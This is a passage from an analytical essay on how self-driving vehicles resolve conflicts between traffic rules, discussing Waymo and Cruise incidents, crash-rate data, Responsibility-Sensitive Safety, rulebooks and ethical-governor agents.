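Legislators cannot list every way of endangering a pedestrian, so traffic law requires drivers to be careful or reasonable, and courts decide afterwards whether a particular driver was. For example, California's vehicle code, which Koopman quotes, requires drivers approaching a person in a crosswalk to "exercise all due care" and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect that person. But a self-driving car needs a speed and a distance before it reaches the crosswalk. Either engineers set those numbers in advance or the car has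 to estimate them, as with the exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Few traffic laws are more exact. Waymo's cars had software for obeying it, and features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because staying stopped for a school bus had come into conflict with getting out of the way of priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the stop arm was still out if its software determined that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The features for priority vehicles had not caused this until a software release in August 2025 changed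 how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, which led the software to determine that the cars were in the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its remedy, fully installed by 17 November, stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped.

The main fault was a conflict of rules, but it showed only when the car made a bad prediction. If the priorities had been right, the car would still have waited, even while wrongly believing it was blocking the bus. The wrong priorities did no visible harm with the old prediction software, so tests might never have revealed them.

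The remedy did not end the violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

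At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

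The rule and the car's first response were both right, but a person described the scene incorrectly. A better ranking of rules could not have prevented this, but a stricter rule might have, such as one that kept the car stopped as long as its own cameras appeared to show a stop arm.

### Emergency scenes and closed roads

In a July letter to the developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called this a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system may work as designed but the design is not good enough. It added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

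The letter does not give a cause for each incident, and the causes probably differ. A car that drives past flares may not have recognised them. A car that blocks an ambulance could have recognised everything and stopped because it had no better rule, in which case the safe default caused the harm.

Later events at Waymo fit this mixture. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The rule that an officer's signal overrides traffic lights and road markings is short, but it is hard to apply. The car must recognize that a person at the roadside is an officer, that the gesture is a signal, and that it applies to this car and is still in force.

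The other November recall was for driving into closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo had already tried to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, gives two possible reasons why the cars drove at speed through freeway construction zones: they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the zone. The first is a conflict between priorities and the second is a misperception, and the report allows for both at once. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers, and another three on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. In one widely shared video, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic behind them.

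California then barred the company from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective steps (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend this remedy for unpredictable machines. Shrinking the operational design domain can make an inadequate set of rules adequate again, but it also makes the service less useful. It does not work for emergency scenes, because a fire can break out on any street.

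### The Cruise crash

The crash that comes closest to an unforeseeable situation happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A pedestrian walked into a crosswalk against the signal, in front of two cars pulling away from a green light. The cars were a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

Koopman used two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The pedestrian was in the taxi's lane for 2.6 seconds, during which the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. She did, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan. The paths that the taxi's software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility.

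The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's lane. By then the taxi was no longer tracking her reliably. Braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her, would have avoided contact. Instead the taxi began to brake at the last moment, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Remote staff connected to the taxi while it was already moving. It stopped only because its software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

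The taxi had a rule for what to do after a crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after that kind of crash. Cruise wrote that with its updated software the car would have stayed where it was.

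The dragging was therefore mainly a case of misperception, because the taxi mistook the crash for a side impact and applied a rule that is sensible for side impacts. Poor judgement had already made things worse, since accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk is hard to reconcile with "all due care". The failure to consider a collision between two other road users is closer to a missing rule.

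Koopman also criticises the choice of rule. The taxi had braked for an unidentified object because it might be a person, so he thinks it should not have moved again without human approval. He suggests the designers may have been responding to public anger over stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic. If so, they weighed clear streets against the risk of moving after a crash long before the crash that left a person under the car.

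A good rule could have covered this sequence of events without anyone foreseeing it, so it does not matter that some Cruise staff called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman proposes that a vehicle should not move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. That rule would have worked without mentioning a Nissan, a crosswalk or a pedestrian thrown from one lane into another.

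### Crash rates

These failures are weak evidence of how often driverless cars crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. They did the study, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

The main obstacle was that operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contact to the regulator, while people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. This left 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from several companies. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no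 expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. So even three people with time to read and discuss could not decide what a reasonable person would have done in about half of the crashes they counted, though many of the descriptions lacked detail.

Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles. The rates per million miles were as follows:

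| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counted crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the vehicle ahead (two-vehicle crashes) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | too few to tell |

Waymo had fewer crashes overall than human drivers, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% fewer. Comparisons by crash type and city are much less certain. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, so its true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to more than three times as high. It did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but that result is based on two crashes. It had no fatal crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have about one over that distance. In Waymo's own comparison, which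 includes more crashes, it had seven that injured cyclists, against a human benchmark of 46, and five that injured pedestrians, against 66.

Teoh and colleagues caution that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The study excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and its results may not apply to new cities or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

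The data also end in December 2024, before the school bus and freeway failures. Later data might not reveal them either, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted in a crash rate. Rare failures are also hard to detect. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the 50 million miles in the study would include about five such collisions at the high end and quite possibly none at the low end.

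Waymo's recall reports describe priorities between driving tasks and predictions of what others will do, but do not mention ethical principles. Waymo's safety record is therefore some evidence that a car does not need to reason about ethics to crash much less often than human drivers. The record is weaker evidence for fixed rules, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to rules rather than to good sensors, prediction and a limited choice of roads.

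### Would a reasoning vehicle have the same gaps?

A vehicle that reasons about its options still needs a world model, which describes the scene and predicts what each option would lead to. If the world model gives two different scenes the same description, the vehicle must treat them alike, whether it uses a list of rules or a moral theory. A taxi that reasoned about its options would also have pulled over if it had been certain it was hit from the side.

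Forecasts also have gaps. Cruise's software based its confident prediction about the crosswalk on what it had learned from data about how pedestrians move. A system trained on examples, including a driving model that reasons in words, can fail when an event is unlike any of them. Engineers can at least read a list of rules and look for what is missing, but no one has written down which situations a trained model's examples cover.

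Reasoning could still help when the vehicle can estimate its own uncertainty. Suppose its developers judge that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. After a crash, the vehicle should then stay still if there is more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody is underneath. The Cruise taxi had just braked for something it treated as a possible person, so if it had made this calculation using the information from a few seconds earlier, it would have stayed where it was. Koopman's fixed rule gives the same answer and has fewer ways to fail.

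The school bus conflict is a better case for reasoning. A vehicle that could reason about the danger to children could have concluded that it should wait even if it was in the bus's way. Nobody would have needed to rank the two rules beforehand, although the developers would have needed to give a child's safety enough weight against delay. In the January incident, the same vehicle might have treated the remote assistant's answer as one piece of evidence and waited because waiting had so little downside. If it had accepted the answer as fact, it would have driven on like the real car.

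Rules make it easier to find such conflicts before they hurt anyone. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and a team can go through every pair and ask what should happen when both rules apply. Waymo's engineers traced the school bus problem to one pair of aims and reversed their order of priority within weeks. But the incidents that continued after the update, and the closed-lane incidents that followed the July recall, show that a car can still break the same rule for other reasons after engineers correct a priority.

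The argument that rules written in advance cannot cover every situation is still strongest for new combinations of familiar features, such as a stopped van that starts to smoke. The recall reports contain few clear examples of this, and instead repeatedly involve school buses, police officers and roadworks. They may understate the problem, since regulators look for patterns, and a strange event that happens once and injures nobody is unlikely to lead to a recall.

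## How do rule-based vehicles settle conflicts between rules?

Waymo's engineers settled the conflict over school buses by reversing the priority of two aims, but only after cars had driven past buses that had their stop arms out. Researchers have tried to do better, either by designing rules that can't contradict each other or by ranking the rules in advance so that a car that can't obey them all breaks the least important ones. Both methods are exact enough for people to prove things about them, which is the main attraction of fixed rules.

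### Rules that cannot contradict each other

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses mathematically the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when an action could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into equations: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

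For the first rule, the model calculates how far a car must stay behind the one in front. It assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up and takes a moment to react. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative, where:

- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car;
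- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- B is the most braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 m in its response time, plus 0.25 m from accelerating, and then needs 55.125 m to stop from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about two seconds' driving.

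If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this will never hit the car in front. Every dangerous period starts from a safe gap, which is by definition long enough for the response to prevent a collision.

The model deals with each nearby car separately. On a straight single-lane road, each car ahead sets an upper limit on how much the vehicle may accelerate, and the vehicle obeys the strictest limit. These limits cannot conflict, because braking hard enough for one car never means braking too little for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change would allow conflicts. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

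*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify that the model prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. It also describes a way to turn the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the original equations do not state the rules in a logical form that lets anyone derive further consequences, so it restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

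RSS is designed to avoid pairs of aims that can conflict, such as Waymo's staying stopped and getting out of the way, but a taxi in a city needs both aims.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. In the example, a front car braking at 10 m/s² stops in 20 m, and a car following at the minimum distance could hit it. The model also assumes that the sensors and software work. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, so the guarantee is only that the car will never cause an accident. There would be no accidents at all only if everyone followed the rules.

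If engineers assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the minimum distance would rise to about 65 m and traffic would hardly flow. If they could count on the rear car braking at 8 m/s², the distance would fall to about 13 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these numbers, which determine what drivers may assume about one another. The formula includes a judgement about how much danger is acceptable to keep traffic moving, although the car itself never compares danger with traffic flow.

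They argue that these assumptions should be accepted because testing alone would take too long. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, whereas the IIHS comparison covered about 50 million. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

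The model's treatment of pedestrians shows what counts as causing an accident. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible under the model. Many human drivers would slow down for a small child, but this rule doesn't require it.

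Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer whose blocked-lane simulations appeared earlier, made a related criticism in an interview with Stanford HAI. RSS does not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but a car in one will still do something, whether its engineers chose that behaviour or it merely emerged from the rules.

### Ranking the rules

Rulebooks are meant for situations where a car has to break some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy.

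A rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. When a car cannot avoid breaking a rule, it can use these scores to break it as little as possible. The method never excludes an option, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car must still "choose the least catastrophic option".

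The designers also rank the rules by priority. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designers can leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. When the designers have put all the rules in a single order, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next one only if there is a tie.

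The blocked-lane case needs at least three rules: keep 1.5 m from the cyclist, get past the van, and stay on the right side of the solid line. Suppose the car's options have these scores:

| Option | Too close to the cyclist | Stuck behind the van | Over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross with a wide margin | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m |
| Squeeze through | 0.7 m | 0 | 0.8 m |

1. The engineers rank the cyclist's safety first and leave the order of the other two rules open.
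2. Squeezing through is worse than either alternative, because it is the only option that violates the top rule. It goes less far over the line than the wide pass does, but that cannot make up for the danger to the cyclist.
3. Waiting and crossing tie on the top rule. Waiting does worse on getting past the van and crossing does worse on the line, so the rulebook does not rank either above the other.
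4. The engineers complete the order. If getting past the van outranks the line, the car crosses with a wide margin. If the line comes first, it waits.
5. An oncoming car would change the scores. With a rule against collisions at the top, crossing would become the worst option and the car would wait, whichever order the engineers chose in step 4.

Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with the planning software for a Renault Zoe that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When they ranked the rule to stay in the lane above the rule to keep clear of the vehicle, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When they reversed the order, the path crossed the lane boundary.

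A strict ranking can be crude, because the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If staying behind the line ranks above making progress, the car will wait all day behind an abandoned van. With the opposite ranking, it will cross the line at once to save a few seconds. A sensible driver would wait a little and then go. Engineers can get closer to this by counting only delays of more than a minute as a violation, but they have to choose that threshold in advance.

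Ranking groups of rules is more manageable than ranking every rule individually. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, far too many for a team to discuss one by one, while a dozen groups make only 66. Censi and colleagues thought that only ranking human safety first was beyond dispute, and that public regulation should settle the other priorities that affect safety and liability.

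One of their own experiments shows why the public might care. The planner was made to register two vehicles as having suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car, travelling at 9.5 m/s, could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because this gave it more room to brake and a slower impact. When avoiding blame ranked above avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, accepting a faster crash so that the other vehicle would be at fault.

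### Ranking rules at driving speed

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such rankings usable in traffic. It expresses 12 ranked rules in a form of temporal logic that also measures how badly a path breaks each rule. Avoiding collisions comes near the top, making way for an ambulance comes above staying in lane, and keeping to a schedule comes last. The paper notes that engineers could in principle resolve every conflict beforehand, but there are often too many combinations to list, so planning software usually resolves conflicts while the vehicle is driving.

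The method rounds each violation to a whole number, writes it in binary, and joins the numbers with the most important rule first. The computer then only has to find the path with the lowest score. In an example where a car is behind a broken-down vehicle, the best path passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, and scores 000101, or 5. A path that ends in a collision scores 110000, or 48. In tests on 1,750 simulated scenarios, this method took an average of 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for one that handled the rules one after another. But the simulated car moved in steps of 0.2 seconds, so even the faster method was too slow to replan at every step in real time.

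A long list of rules can also be less complete than it looks. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, but those for turn signals and lane choice are placeholders that no behaviour can violate. Two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded expert driver, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement.

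The right ranking of rules may depend on the vehicle and on who is asked. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may outrank the rules of the road. It also describes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the ranking matches people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, other researchers place ethical rules above legal ones, so that a car that breaks the law can explain that it was following a higher rule. Human drivers can sometimes argue something similar in court with the defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to prevent greater harm.

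Even a complete ranking of the rules may not settle what the car should do, because the outcome also depends on what other people do. The original rulebooks could be used to judge an outcome only once everyone's movements were known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds to each rule a way of measuring risk, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold below which the risk counts as zero.

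The paper's worked example uses made-up probabilities. A car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. If it keeps its speed, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 in 100 because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, although the impact would be slower. The car can avoid a collision altogether by braking to a stop, which holds up traffic, or by moving a metre sideways, which takes it out of its lane.

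The same rules in the same order can make any of the four options best, depending on the designer's other choices. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. With a stricter limit, it stops or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane. It slows gently if the designer considers only the worst possible impact and sets the threshold between the two impact speeds. A pedestrian would therefore not learn much about how the car will behave from a published order of the rules.

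### Keeping bystanders out of it

Gerdes and colleagues at Ford took their priorities from the law, as Gerdes explained to Stanford HAI. They propose that a car should always uphold the duty of care it owes to other road users, and should break the traffic code only when necessary to avoid a collision. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that society has already defined how safe is safe enough through the duties it places on human drivers.

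If everyone fulfilled these duties, only mechanical failures or events such as a falling tree would cause collisions. When somebody breaks one, for instance by running a red light, the car still owes that person a duty of care. It must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but must not endanger anyone else to do so. Gerdes describes this as resolving the conflict with the person who created it.

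Suppose the cyclist beside the van suddenly swerves in front of the self-driving car. If the other lane is empty, the car should cross the solid line, because a collision is worse than a traffic violation. If another car is coming, the self-driving car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will probably hit the cyclist. It does not compare the likely injuries or count the people in the other car. Gerdes doubts that any car could reliably make such a calculation in an instant, and thinks a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

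The proposal is easy to understand, and it gives people who follow the rules a reason not to fear these cars. But it can also give results that are hard to accept:

- A child runs into the road after a ball. The car could avoid the child by scraping the side of a car in the next lane, at little risk to the people inside. The child created the conflict and the other driver did nothing wrong, so the rule forbids the scrape, even if braking alone will not save the child.
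- The brakes fail as five people are crossing legally, and the only way to miss them is to steer towards one person on the pavement. None of the six created the conflict, so the rule does not identify anyone with whom to resolve it. If the car may not redirect harm to a bystander, it hits the five. Foot thought that a tram driver in much the same position should steer towards the one.
- On a motorway with a limit of 65 mph, most people are driving at 80. Wongpiromsarn points out that either keeping to the limit or matching the traffic might increase the risk of an accident. Gerdes rejects speeding merely because people do it, and a general increase in risk is hardly the same as an imminent collision, so the car should keep to 65 even if that turns out to be more dangerous.

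The case of the child is the most troubling, because people do not usually think a child loses the claim to protection by making a mistake. Gerdes could reply that the car must still do its best to protect the child, and that no one can know beforehand that a scrape will be harmless. That reply gets weaker as cars get better at predicting the results of collisions.

### Braking by default

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, proposes the simpler rule that a car facing a crash should brake and not swerve unless it has good reason to. Hölzer argues that the results of swerving are less certain. A car that brakes in its lane loses speed and stays roughly where other people expect it to be, whereas swerving may take it towards someone its sensors missed, or off the road, where it may lose its grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz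 but wrote the article as a doctoral student.

Wongpiromsarn mentions a real crash in Romania that illustrates the danger. A Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in the road, crossed into the other lane and hit an oncoming car.

Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The regulation allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer notes that it is useless to ask a human to take over moments before a crash, so Level 3 and Level 4 cars face the same decision.

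Braking can still be the wrong choice. If a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a fallen motorcyclist 15 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit the person at nearly 13 m/s (about 46 km/h). If the next lane is empty, swerving could avoid the collision. The regulation would permit this only if the car can establish that the lane is empty and that it can swerve safely. A car with a slightly uncertain view of its blind spot would brake and hit the motorcyclist. Hard braking also puts the driver behind at risk, particularly if that driver has left much less than the 40 m that RSS would require.

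The default therefore works best when the car has little information. Once the car can reliably compare braking and swerving, it needs a rule for when the difference is large enough to justify swerving. Choosing that rule means deciding how much extra risk to put on people in the next lane. Hölzer accepts that swerving may become legitimate if cars can manage these uncertainties.

### Is choosing the least violation already moral reasoning?

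One could argue that the car is an explicit ethical agent, since it closely matches the earlier description. The engineers ranked some considerations in advance, but they didn't decide what the car should do about this particular van, cyclist and gap in the traffic. The car decided that when it arrived, by comparing its options against the ranked considerations. Halder and colleagues have the car resolve conflicts while driving because nobody can list all the combinations beforehand, the same reason that supporters of moral reasoning give. The car can also give a reason for its choice, for example that squeezing through would have endangered the cyclist.

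The other answer is that the car only does arithmetic. Its procedure works the same way whether a rule concerns a cyclist's life or a passenger's comfort, and if somebody reversed the order, it would put comfort ahead of the cyclist's life just as reliably. On this view, people did all the moral thinking when they chose the rules, the scores and the ranking. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably agree, since they do not think a car that maximises a table of utilities is engaged in ethics. The car also cannot detect when its ranking has led to something absurd, such as waiting all day behind an abandoned van.

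The first answer fits rulebooks better if moral reasoning on the spot means using given principles and the facts of the case to work out which option is best. A car can do this even if it cannot question its ranking of the rules, since the explicit agents that Dennis and Fisher describe cannot choose their own criteria of right and wrong either. It does matter that the top rules concern harm to people, because a rulebook about comfort and punctuality would use the same procedure without any ethical content.

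RSS is different because a car that follows it checks a distance and brakes without comparing one person's safety with another's. Such a car is an implicit ethical agent, as is a car that always brakes in an emergency. A car that may swerve when swerving is at least as safe as braking is closer to one that follows a rulebook, since it has to compare the danger to the person ahead with the danger to people in the next lane. The duty-of-care car falls somewhere between these two kinds. It has to judge who created the conflict and whether swerving would endanger anyone else, but it may not then trade one person's injury against another's.

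## How can a vehicle check its options against ethical principles?

A rulebook expresses every violation as a number, such as metres over the line. Symbolic agents instead use logic to choose between plans, based on statements such as "the lane is blocked" or "this plan might injure a person". Engineers can read both the statements and the reasoning, so they can check the agent's decisions in advance. Much of this work comes from Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, of the University of Manchester, and their colleagues.

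### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most of these programs are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is a statement that the program treats as true, although it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the agent is currently pursuing. The agent also has a library of plans, which a programmer normally writes in advance. Each plan has three parts, shown here for a car behind a stopped van:

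- a trigger: the car acquires the goal of getting past an obstruction;
- a guard: the car believes that a stopped vehicle is blocking its lane;
- a body: stop, wait for a minute and check again.

The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, looks for plans whose trigger and guard fit the situation, selects one and carries out its next step. It sends commands such as "follow this route" to ordinary control software, which does the steering and braking.

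*Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a BDI agent that drives a simulated taxi without reasoning about ethics. If the agent believes it can get round an obstacle, it keeps driving. If it believes a collision is unavoidable, it hands control to a human if one is ready to drive, and otherwise sounds an alarm and brakes. Alves and colleagues chose this default because people disagree about trolley cases and some countries may forbid programming an answer to them. The agent never compares one person's safety with another's, so it is an implicit ethical agent.

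### Ethical governors

The usual way to add ethics to such a program is with an ethical governor. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed a governor for autonomous weapons. It intercepted any command to use lethal force, gathered information about the situation in logical form, and vetoed the command if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. If the command passed, the governor searched for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage and still probably hit the target.

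Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a different kind of governor, which simulates the results of each option, including how people nearby will move. Their robot can therefore leave its own task to intercept somebody who is walking towards danger. A governor that can only veto actions could not do this unless the robot's other software had already generated that option.

In a lecture, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis contrasts governors with global ethical systems, in which every decision is an ethical decision. A car with a global system would apply its principles even when choosing between two empty lanes. A governor acts only at certain points, so engineers can add it to existing driving software and check it separately. But somebody has to choose those points. When the Cruise taxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, its software predicted she would be out of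 the way in time, so a governor that reviewed only emergencies would not have intervened.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Ethan is a BDI agent with a governor built into the way it selects plans. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) presented the method in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe the prototype in detail in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. It works like this:

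1. In normal operation, the agent uses plans that engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of traffic law.
2. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried its plans without success, it asks a separate planner for new ones.
3. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.
4. The agent compares the labels, using a ranking of concerns that its designers supplied, and carries out the least bad plan.
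5. If that plan fails, the agent rules it out and tries the least bad of those remaining.

To compare two plans, the agent in effect cancels out violations of equal rank, one for one. The better plan is the one that has no violations left or whose worst remaining violation is less serious. Any number of minor violations is therefore better than one serious violation. The method considers only whether a plan violates a concern, while a rulebook also considers by how much.

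Dennis and colleagues tested the method on three cases that they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. All three involved uncrewed aircraft. Two of them look like this, with higher numbers for worse violations:

| Case | Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left (chosen) | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| | Turn right | own aircraft (1), a person (3) |
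| | Go straight on | a crewed aircraft (4) |
| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty public road (chosen) | low-flying rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) |
| | Land in a field with power lines | own aircraft (1), low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) |
| | Land in a field with people | low-flying rule (2), people (5) |

In the third case, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft matches the turn. The agent then turns left, which breaks the rule, and the other aircraft matches that turn too. Finally, the agent chooses to return to base, which carries some risk of a collision, over an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and two lesser ones.

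These cases test little beyond the agent's choice between plans. The researchers wrote the plans and labels for each case by hand, so the agent never had to determine whether a field contained people.

### The blocked lane

A car could use the same method with three concerns: not holding up traffic (1), not crossing a solid line (2) and not endangering a cyclist (3).

1. The car stops behind the van and waits for a minute, as its ordinary plan requires. The van does not move, so the plan has failed and the car asks its planner for alternatives.
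2. The planner returns three plans. Waiting longer would hold up traffic (1). Crossing with a wide margin would break the rule about the line (2). Squeezing through would break the same rule and endanger the cyclist (2 and 3).
3. The car waits longer, because that is the least serious violation.
4. The van still does not move. The car rules out waiting and crosses the line with a wide margin.
5. Suppose an oncoming car forces it to turn back. The only plan left is to squeeze through, so it squeezes past the cyclist.

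The car behaves sensibly up to step 4. It waits for a while and then goes, which a rulebook's strict ranking alone would not make it do. Step 5 is dangerous because the car could have kept waiting. Ruling out failed plans suits an aircraft about to collide with another, since it cannot stop in mid-air. For a car, engineers would have to keep "wait" as an available option, however often it had failed.

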